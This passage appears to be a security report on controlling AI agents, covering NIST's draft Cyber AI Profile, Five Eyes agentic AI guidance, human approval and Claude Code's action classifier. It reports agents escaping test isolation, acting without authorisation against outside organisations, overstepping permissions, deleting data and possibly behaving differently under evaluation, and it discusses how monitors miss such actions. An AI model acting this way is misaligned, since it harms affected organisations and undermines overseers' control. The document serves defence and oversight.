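| Continuous security tests by its own models | Agents found new ways out during the pause, and OpenAI says it fixed them |

The table shows that OpenAI became much more willing to stop, but its isolation failed again within a month because of an ordinary configuration mistake. The technical report had warned that agents would find and use such mistakes. Barring internet access altogether is a cruder control than a list of approved destinations, but it leaves less to misconfigure. It also makes some training harder, because certain tasks need material from the web, so OpenAI may come under pressure to relax it.

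OpenAI has also been searching its older records for similar behaviour. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The reports don't say how serious these cases were, and some may have involved no more than an agent trying a password it had found. If most of these organisations hadn't noticed the activity themselves, they were relying on OpenAI's logs to find out about it.

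## NIST's draft profile: AI controls in the Cybersecurity Framework

Several of OpenAI's failures in July were gaps in coverage, such as tests that ran without its best monitors. A checklist can help an organisation find such gaps in advance. NIST published a preliminary draft of one, Internal Report 8596, on 16 December 2025. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), goes through NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and adds what changes when AI is involved.

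The framework divides its six functions into 106 outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as making, protecting and testing backups. A profile adapts these outcomes to one field. NIST has made profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The AI profile is meant for organisations that already have a security programme. Where AI makes no difference, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

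Megas and colleagues sort their advice under three headings. "Secure" covers the organisation's own AI systems. "Defend" covers the use of AI in security work, such as sorting alerts. "Thwart" covers attacks that other people carry out with AI, such as convincing phishing emails or agents that search a network for weaknesses. Under each heading, they rate every outcome 1 for high priority, 2 for moderate or 3 for "foundational", which means less urgent but still necessary. They acknowledge that choosing the 318 ratings was "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to change them to suit their own risks.

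Seven of the 22 outcomes in the Protect function are rated 1 under Secure. They cover identities, access permissions, staff training, stored data, data in use, configuration and logs. A small company with one agent could reasonably start with these seven.

### Six outcomes and the invoice agent

The table lists six outcomes that are relevant to the accounts-payable agent. The last two concern response and recovery, although the framework puts response plans under Identify and backups under Protect.

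| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart | Words from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access permissions (PR.AA-05) | 1 | 2 | 1 | "granting only the permissions necessary to carry out their role" |
| Data in use (PR.DS-10) | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI "always has the potential to leak sensitive data" |
| Network access (PR.IR-01) | 2 | 2 | 1 | "restricted by the principle of least privilege" |
| Monitoring of running systems (DE.CM-09) | 1 | 1 | 2 | "new monitoring is needed to track actions taken by AI" |
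| Response plans (ID.IM-04) | 3 | 3 | 2 | "reducing the scope of access a model has" |
| Backups (PR.DS-11) | 2 | 3 | 3 | "protected, regularly tested backups of critical AI assets" |

The agent already meets most of the outcome on permissions, since it can submit payments but can't edit the supplier register. But the outcome also includes separation of duties, which means that whoever requests a payment shouldn't also approve it. A clerk approves the agent's payments above £5,000. Below that, the only separate control is whatever fixed check the company has put in front of the finance system, so the company should treat that check as an approver and prevent the agent's developers from changing it on their own.

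For data in use, Megas and colleagues compare conventional database queries, which return exactly the records specified, with searches by meaning, which return whatever seems relevant. Searching by meaning makes it harder to control what data the model receives and passes on. Copilot searched this way, and EchoLeak exploited it. The company can avoid the problem by giving the invoice agent an exact lookup, since the agent needs only one supplier's record at a time. An assistant that answers open questions can't rely on exact lookups.

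The outcome on network access would limit the agent's machine to the mailbox, the register and the finance system. Its priority of 2 under Secure seems too low, because egress controls failed in both EchoLeak and the Hugging Face breach. The draft came out before the breach, but six months after EchoLeak became public.

To monitor the agent, the company would record its inputs, outputs and tool calls and look for departures from its normal work, such as an unexpected file or a call to an unfamiliar service. Under a related outcome (DE.CM-01), the draft advises logging the traffic of AI systems separately, so that responders can tell whether a person or an agent started an action. For this to work, the agent needs its own identity, which the draft also recommends and which NIST's agent identity project is meant to make practical. These measures would not catch a payment to bank details that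 a criminal had already changed in the register.

The response plan is to cut back what the model can reach, find the fault in the logs, and restore a stable version. Cutting back access is often better than switching the agent off. The company could remove the payment tool and let the agent keep sorting invoices, so the finance team would lose less work and might act sooner on a doubtful alert. The plan also depends on an inventory of AI systems, which the profile lists under a different outcome. OpenAI's slow shutdown of its research model makes a rating of 3 for response plans under Secure hard to justify.

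The draft's list of things to back up includes model versions, clean training data and configuration files. A company that rents its model from a provider probably holds only the configuration files, along with its prompts and access policies. After a fraud, a copy of the supplier register from before the bank details changed would be more useful. Backups should also be "protected" from deletion by the agent itself, which was the risk in the PocketOS case.

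### Where guardrails and zero trust appear

The word "guardrails" appears under five outcomes in the Govern, Identify and Protect tables. Two of the entries apply to AI in general, and both contain the instruction to establish "guardrails and backup plans" without explaining what a guardrail is. The other three, all under Defend, cover the balance between guardrails and human review, the use of guardrails and output filters to prevent leaks, and the need to track versions of guardrail rules.

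This is awkward because Megas and colleagues limit the advice under Defend to AI that does security work, so someone responsible for an invoice agent would read the Secure column. For data in use, that column explains why leaks are hard to prevent but doesn't mention guardrails. Elsewhere it only implies them, for example by suggesting monitoring for hostile inputs or requiring approval before an agent runs code.

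Zero trust has a similar problem. The draft mentions it as something AI can help defenders adapt and as a protection against attackers who use AI. It cites NIST's own *Zero Trust Architecture* for the outcome on identities, but does so under Thwart. A reader who searched for the term might conclude that zero trust is for keeping out other people's AI. The Secure column does contain much of the substance, including separate identities, least privilege and limits on network access, but it has less on deciding each request. The nearest advice is again under Defend, where the draft recommends human approval or "policy-based checks" before an AI system changes a network or uses a privilege. This amounts to a policy decision point, though the draft doesn't call it one, and a payment agent needs one as much as a security agent does.

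The company should therefore read all three columns for any agent that can act. NIST asked reviewers whether publishing the three sets of advice separately would be useful. Some readers would probably welcome a shorter document, but people who build ordinary agents would be even less likely to find the advice on guardrails unless NIST moved it first.

### From outcomes to specific controls

An outcome such as "restrict the agent's network access" can be interpreted in many ways, so the profile lists relevant security controls beside each outcome. These come from NIST's more detailed catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The catalogue covers every kind of computer system, so many of its controls need adjusting for an agent. NIST plans to do this with overlays, which select controls for one kind of system and add instructions on how to apply them.

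Here is how that could work for the invoice agent. The first two lines follow the profile and the catalogue, while the third is an invented example of what an overlay might add:

```
outcome:   protect networks from unauthorized access (PR.IR-01)
control:   boundary protection (SC-07)
overlay:   let an agent connect only to systems its tools need
setting:   allow mailbox, supplier register, finance system;
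           block everything else
```

An auditor could check the last line in a few minutes. The first line could start an argument.

NIST called this project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, until October 2026. The current project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five planned overlays. A copy of the page from 2 December 2026 shows how far they had got:

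| Overlay | Status |
|---|---|
| Generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model | Proposed; no draft announced |
| Predictive AI | Annotated outline released in January 2026 |
| A single AI agent | Proposed; no draft announced |
| Several AI agents working together | Proposed; no draft announced |
| Security controls for AI developers | Proposed; no draft announced |

The outline for predictive AI (systems that produce forecasts or scores) is a discussion draft. NIST (2026) plans to build its contents into two further reports, 8605 and 8605A. The overlay for developers would draw on existing guidance. NIST (2025) describes the benefit of linking the catalogue's controls to its advice on secure software development and on preventing misuse of powerful models.

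The overlays are well behind schedule. NIST aimed to release a public draft of the first one early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, then address the use cases one at a time. At the end of May 2026, the publications list on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025) contained a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning but no overlay.

NIST's decision to begin with predictive models is also unfortunate for anyone with an agent. A predictive model may produce a bad score, but it doesn't normally send emails or submit payments. NIST may have had good reasons to start with a simpler system, but for now the owner of an invoice agent has to take the control numbers from the profile and adapt the controls without help. A firm of 20 people probably won't do that, although a company with a compliance department can.

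### What reviewers wanted changed

NIST held a workshop on the draft on 14 January 2026 and took written comments until the end of the month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes as governance, the stability of the profile over time, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, inconsistent terms, the need for more specific guidance, and the opportunities for AI in defence.

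The complaint about terms is understandable, because the December draft leaves AI undefined so that the text will stay useful as the technology changes, and it leaves the glossary for a later version. The draft applies one set of priorities to language models, search engines and programs that balance the load on a power grid, but an outcome that is urgent for an agent with access to a bank account may hardly matter for a program that forecasts a restaurant's lunch sales.

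Participants also wanted guidance tied to particular risks and use cases, which conflicts with their concern about how long the profile would remain valid, because specific advice about agents goes out of date quickly. NIST's split between the profile and the overlays could meet both requests if the profile stated lasting outcomes and the overlays held the details that need frequent revision. Without the overlays, the profile has to do both, which is another reason their delay matters.

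NIST responded with three online working sessions on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May. According to NIST (2026), the first covered the profile's content, including clearer wording for the priorities and considerations. The others covered additional technical content and ease of use. These subjects match the complaints fairly well. Ease of use needs attention, since the draft's tables run to about 70 pages and NIST asked whether people would prefer a spreadsheet.

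It isn't yet possible to tell which changes NIST accepted. NIST planned to publish the next version, called the initial public draft, during 2026, but a copy of its project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, dated 14 November 2026 still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The December 2025 text therefore remains the one to work from, though NIST warns that it may change significantly. A company that uses it should record the version and avoid building anything expensive around an individual priority rating.

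### Why the page now says "SI"

The Cyber AI Profile is now the main publication of the Cyber SI Profile project. The names differ because of a US executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NIST explains that the order requires federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the overlay project on 20 October for this reason, but it didn't alter documents it had already issued.

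The change doesn't affect any control. It applies to federal bodies, and private companies can keep writing "AI" in their policies. But the new term is misleading for most of the systems it covers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which doesn't describe an agent that reads invoices. The project page now uses "Generative SI" for ordinary tools that produce text and images.

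The abbreviation causes a more practical problem because "SI" already stands for System and Information Integrity in SP 800-53. That family of controls includes system monitoring, or SI-04, which the profile cites repeatedly. A future overlay could therefore include an instruction to apply SI-04 to an SI system, using "SI" in two senses. Reviewers had asked for more consistent terms, and the order makes that harder for NIST to deliver. Searching under both names will help readers find the guidance, since older documents and outside references will keep the original terms.

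### Using a voluntary profile to join the controls

The profile is voluntary, and NIST doesn't inspect private companies for compliance. A customer can still make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract. The draft suggests requiring suppliers of AI tools to disclose the scope of their models and data and to help during incidents. Drift's customers might have learned of the theft sooner if their contracts had included such a clause with a deadline for notification. Large customers can insist on a clause like this, but small ones usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

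Inside a company, the profile is useful mainly because it gives developers, the identity team and the SOC one list to work from. They can assign an owner to each outcome and see which ones have none. The draft also raises questions that managers tend to leave until an emergency. One entry under Defend recommends defining in advance the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy. OpenAI wrote such a rule only after the breach, and it included a time limit, which the profile doesn't suggest.

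The profile is much weaker on how the controls should work together. It treats permissions, guardrails, logs and response plans as separate outcomes, and a company could meet each of them without connecting them. A company that runs Microsoft's Defender without the connector that sends alerts to the SOC could truthfully report having both a guardrail and a monitoring system. It could also claim to have guardrails even if they fail open. The draft comes closest to requiring a connection when it advises that logs should show whether a response "matched policy", but it doesn't specify who should receive that record or how quickly.

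The company has to write these requirements itself. For the invoice agent, one might be that a record of every blocked payment reaches the SIEM within a minute, with the agent's identity and the rule that blocked it. Another might be that an analyst can remove the agent's payment tool within five minutes at any hour. The company can test both by sending a false invoice through the system and timing the alert and the removal. If the guardrail blocks the payment but no alert reaches the SOC, the company has found a fault it could easily have missed by only completing the profile.

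## The Five Eyes guidance and its use in US agencies

Official advice written specifically for agents does more than NIST's draft profile to connect the controls. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including two from the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the NSA announced the guidance on 30 April 2026, although people usually date it to May.

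### AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity

The six agencies argue that organisations should manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT. Organisations also already know how to control access, monitor systems and respond to incidents. Recent breaches mostly support this argument. The thief in the Drift breach used stolen tokens, and OpenAI's agents exploited a shared credential and a service with too much network access. A separate AI security team might have concentrated on prompt injection and missed both.

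The argument is weaker for attacks on the model itself, because ordinary software doesn't treat the text it processes as instructions. The six agencies admit that governance designed for people doesn't always suit AI agents and that the relevant standards are immature. They also warn that inspecting one component at a time misses faults that arise between components. To find these faults, they recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that examines how the people and machines in a system control one another. This analysis of OpenAI's tests would have covered the sandbox, who could stop a test, and what those people knew about the agents' message board.

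The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider whether a simpler tool would do or whether the task needs doing at all. Read literally, this would let an invoice agent sort invoices and prepare payments but not submit them. Yet much of the document explains how to protect privileged actions and critical systems, evidently for organisations that go further. After the Hugging Face breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) put the advice more loosely, telling organisations to start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy.

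It can be hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for a user. The assistant altered the gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The harm came from what the assistant could change, so an organisation should judge risk by an agent's access as well as its task.

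### What the guidance recommends

The table groups the main recommendations by type of control. The six agencies don't rate their advice by maturity, so the division into columns is this report's judgement.

| Control | Established practice | Methods still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Lists of forbidden actions; limits built into a tool's interface; approved lists of tools and versions | Filters that judge the meaning of text; a second agent that checks new tasks |
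| Threat detection and response | Logs that agents can't alter; alerts on unusual activity; rehearsed incident plans; a way to restore an earlier version | Comparing an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour; noticing when its goals drift; agents that check one another |
| Zero trust | Least privilege; a separate identity for each agent; short-lived credentials; separated networks | Trust scores that fall after unusual behaviour |

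Three recommendations join these controls, although the guidance lists them under separate headings and leaves readers to connect them.

One control in the Five Eyes guidance is a central policy decision point that checks an agent's identity and permissions at every request. In the guidance's example, an organisation checks the permissions of a customer support agent only once, at startup. An attacker later compromises a scheduling tool the agent uses and, because the agent still relies on the startup check, can reach account functions, billing and refunds. If permissions were checked at each request, the SOC could withdraw one and the change would apply to the agent's next action.

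The guidance also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so that detection tightens access control without waiting for an analyst. However, an outsider who can trigger a guardrail by sending emails could use such a rule to disable a company's agent, which is another reason to remove one permission instead of suspending the whole agent.

Finally, the six agencies want organisations to prioritise reviewing high-risk incidents, including cases where a guardrail triggers or a human reviewer refuses an action. Human refusals are useful to include because they produce far fewer false alerts than a text filter. A clerk who rejects a payment, for example, normally has a reason.

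### The procurement agent under these controls

The guidance gives the example of a procurement agent whose owner, for convenience, gave it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts and reviewed that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then gets in through a minor tool in the agent's workflow, alters contracts and approves payments.

The recommended registry of vetted tools would stop an unknown tool, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had compromised a supplier the organisation trusted, as happened with Drift. Least privilege would help more in that case. The six agencies suggest dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The agent that used the compromised tool could then read contracts, but only a different agent could change them, and neither could approve a payment.

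The tool's output might still lead the second agent to alter a contract. The decision point could stop the resulting payment if its policy refused payments under any contract changed in the past two days until a person confirmed the change. A similar rule for supplier records would stop the earlier fraud in which a criminal changed the bank details before sending an ordinary invoice.

The organisation could also write a rule for restricting the agent:

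```
if a guardrail or a clerk refuses 2 payments in one day:
    remove the permission to request payments
    keep the permission to read contracts
    alert the SOC
```

The numbers here are invented because the guidance gives no thresholds or response times. A real organisation would have to work out how often honest mistakes lead to refused payments.

Some fraud would get through. If the attacker raised a contract price by 2% and waited a week, the payment would pass the policy and a busy clerk would probably approve it. The guidance recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Those records wouldn't stop the payment, but they could help an investigator trace the price change to the compromised tool.

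### Recommendations that are ahead of the evidence

NIST's zero trust design already allows a confidence score for each access request. Scoring an agent is harder because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge, the same prompt can lead to different actions. The guidance doesn't explain how to calculate a trust score or offer evidence that a low score predicts misconduct. A patient attacker could also keep an agent's behaviour normal until the theft.

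Comparing an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour can also miss an attack if the agent states its plan and follows it. The OpenAI agent that called its attack "arguably unauthorized" went on to do what it had described, so a monitor would have found no mismatch. Such a monitor is better suited to agents that hide their purpose, which the guidance warns some AI systems have shown they can do.

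Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach for Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews proposed actions in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those can't mislead it. When Anthropic added the explanations and the tools' results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic considers monitoring a model's reasoning a complementary check, and an organisation could run both if it kept the two monitors separate.

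The guidance's biggest problem is evaluation. The six agencies advise organisations to give an agent more autonomy in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when it is ready. But they admit that results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Models may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. Organisations would therefore do better to rely on an agent's record in real work, starting with actions that staff can reverse.

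Even that record may be incomplete. The guidance says that tools can operate outside what an organisation monitors. The log would then show that an agent called a tool but not what the tool did next, so a compromised tool could send data out without the log recording it.

### Do federal agencies know what their agents can reach?

Larry Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope claims that the guidance's "core instruction" is to know what an agent can reach before giving it access, and he calls this a named federal security requirement. The guidance contains only recommendations. The closest one is to keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that aren't listed. An inventory of what each agent can access is still a good idea, since a registry of names alone wouldn't show that an agent could open the payroll system.

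Kovalsky cites a May 2026 Market Connections survey, sponsored by Netskope, of 275 federal civilian and defence IT and security leaders. Only 11% said their agency had fully integrated AI into its zero trust design, and 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI activity through APIs, which is how agents usually act. GovExec's *From Policy to Practice*, which presents the same survey, adds that 13% enforce security policy consistently across agents, applications and devices. It also describes "near-universal agreement" that agencies should govern AI like any other identity, but the closest figure Kovalsky gives is 78%. The respondents were judging their own agencies, and Netskope sells products to close the gaps they reported.

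In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. According to FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, only five had addressed all the guidance that GAO selected, and officials at the others cited limited staff and money among the reasons. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) lists some of the gaps, including incomplete identification of the people, programs and systems involved. An agency that hasn't finished identifying these will struggle to determine what its AI agents can reach.

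GAO's audit examined plans for zero trust in general, so it doesn't measure how well agencies control AI agents. It also doesn't contradict CISA's Greg Bird, who said the next day that 90% of the large agencies had begun to implement zero trust. Bird wants agencies to show that the tools detect threats and limit attackers' movements, which neither his figure nor GAO's measures.

Federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI use. They reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than in 2024, according to FedScoop (2026). But these inventories mainly record what agencies use AI for, and not every agency has published one each year. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published none for 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, listing seven early-stage uses.

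Giving AI agents separate identities would make an access inventory much easier to keep. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of the organisations surveyed couldn't clearly tell AI agents from humans. The survey wasn't specific to government, but an agency whose agents work under employees' accounts has the same problem.

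Detection and response also have gaps. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit of cloud services at selected agencies, found that some agencies didn't fully monitor their security controls and some had no documented incident response plan. At an agency without such a plan, an automatic restriction on an AI agent would be of limited use, because nobody would have decided who investigates it or who restores the agent's access.

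### How common are agent incidents?

The most quoted figure is that 65% of organisations had an incident involving an AI agent in the past year. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, which surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the survey, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, although 68% were confident they could see their agents. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so many of the unknown ones may be old experiments that still hold working credentials.

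IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* repeats the 65% without naming the sponsor, and says the incidents resulted in data exposure, disruption and financial losses. Most didn't have all three effects. The association reported data exposure for 61%, disruption for 43% and financial losses for 35%. It also said no respondent reported an incident without a material effect on the business, which is surprising because most kinds of security incident include many minor cases. This suggests that respondents counted only incidents serious enough to remember.

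Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published five days earlier, put the share of organisations with an agent incident at 47%. A different vendor, Zenity, commissioned it. In that survey, 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, so some respondents evidently didn't count this as an incident. The 18-point gap between the two surveys probably reflects differences in wording and sampling. Agent incidents seem common among people who answer such surveys, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate for organisations in general.

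Figures about government agencies can be even harder to trace. *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a FedScoop opinion article, says that 44% of organisations had minimal or no visibility into agents' activity. It cites a bulletin from a US defence counterintelligence agency but gives the figure without describing the survey's sample, so readers can't tell whether the survey included any federal agencies.

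### The dispute over human approval

The Five Eyes guidance tells organisations to require a person's approval before agents take high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. Organisations should quarantine a request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it.

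The PocketOS case shows why deletion belongs on the list. IT Brew reports that the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Requiring approval is harder for sending data out, because an agent that searches the web may contact outside servers hundreds of times a day, and a person who had to approve each connection would soon stop checking them.

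NIST's Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call this problem consent fatigue. They compare it to an attack in which a criminal who has someone's password sends sign-in requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". An agent that constantly asks for permission can train its user to give in the same way, without any attacker. The approval then gives a false impression of accountability, because the log lists a person who never really made a decision. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that agents may use such requests to obtain passwords.

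On 21 October 2026, officials from two federal agencies took different positions on human oversight. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop". Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

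Phogat's and Rojas's positions may be closer than they sound. Phogat didn't say that a person must approve every tool call, and Rojas, as MeriTalk reported him, didn't object to approval for the most serious actions. A rough calculation shows that they would have to limit approval to a small share of actions. If an agency's agents take 100,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving everything would require about 833 hours of work a day, or more than 100 full-time staff. Approving only 1% of actions would take about eight hours a day.

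Agencies may not know how many people they could assign to this work. In a review that ended in September 2025, GAO found that 22 of 23 agencies had partial or no data on the size and cost of their contract cybersecurity workforce, according to FedScoop's *Cyber contractor workforce details a mystery to most agencies, GAO finds*. This makes Rojas's concern about contract support difficult to check or plan for.

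### What people approve in practice

Anthropic's earlier account gave an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which is more worrying. Too many prompts may lead people to turn the checks off altogether.

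Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The classifier that Anthropic calls auto mode judged the same commands. The published totals give these results:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
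| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have caught 89.6%, so these human reviewers added almost nothing. They also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the eight-hour day of approvals calculated above would mean about 1,000 prompts, far too many for one person to judge well.

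Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an official guarding a live database. They had also come to write code, whereas a finance clerk's job is to examine payments. The experiment is good evidence against asking programmers to approve routine commands, but weaker evidence against having a trained reviewer look at a few serious ones.

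Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gives some support to an alternative that NIST mentions, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's work instead of each step. People evidently read the plans, but they may often reject one because they want a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a security problem. Flight plans also share CaMeL's difficulty with open-ended tasks.

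Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This agrees with the Five Eyes guidance and is reasonable if the reviewer sees only a few such requests and has time to check them. Before a payment reaches the reviewer, the system should reject anything that a fixed rule can catch. The reviewer should then see the supplier's registered account beside the proposed one.

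### Stopping an agent automatically

Vendors have been promoting "kill switches" to federal agencies. At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal said that employees responsible for an agent need one, along with a gateway outside the model that can interrupt its access. In December, according to MeriTalk, Nitin Pillai of Appgate argued that a SOC may be too slow to stop an agent by hand. Appgate was still developing a product to detect unusual behaviour and quarantine the agent, so there were no results yet. Automatic blocking seems rare in practice. In the survey that Token Security sponsored, 38% required a person's approval when an agent exceeded its scope, 24% logged it and 11% blocked it automatically.

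Claude Code has a simpler automatic stop, supported by some published measurements. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user for instructions. If no user is present, it ends the program.

False alarms should rarely trigger this. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before it was wrongly blocked 20 times. False alarms could cluster, however, if the agent kept retrying the same harmless action.

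Missed dangers are the larger concern. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Suppose an agent keeps trying to do something dangerous and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that one succeeds before three blocks in a row stop the agent is:

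1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

Similar attempts would probably fail for similar reasons, so the real chance may well be lower. But letting an agent try again reduces safety somewhat, and for deletions or payments it would be better to stop the agent at the first block. Anthropic later reported that changes to the classifier had lowered its miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

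Stopping an agent automatically can itself cause damage. Pillai accepts that an organisation may want to keep a person in charge of shutdowns for mission-critical systems, because a false alarm could interrupt essential work. If an agent stops halfway through updating benefit records, some people's records will have changed and others won't. The agency therefore needs a tested way to finish or reverse the work. The Five Eyes guidance recommends rollback and partial operation after a failure, but only in general terms.
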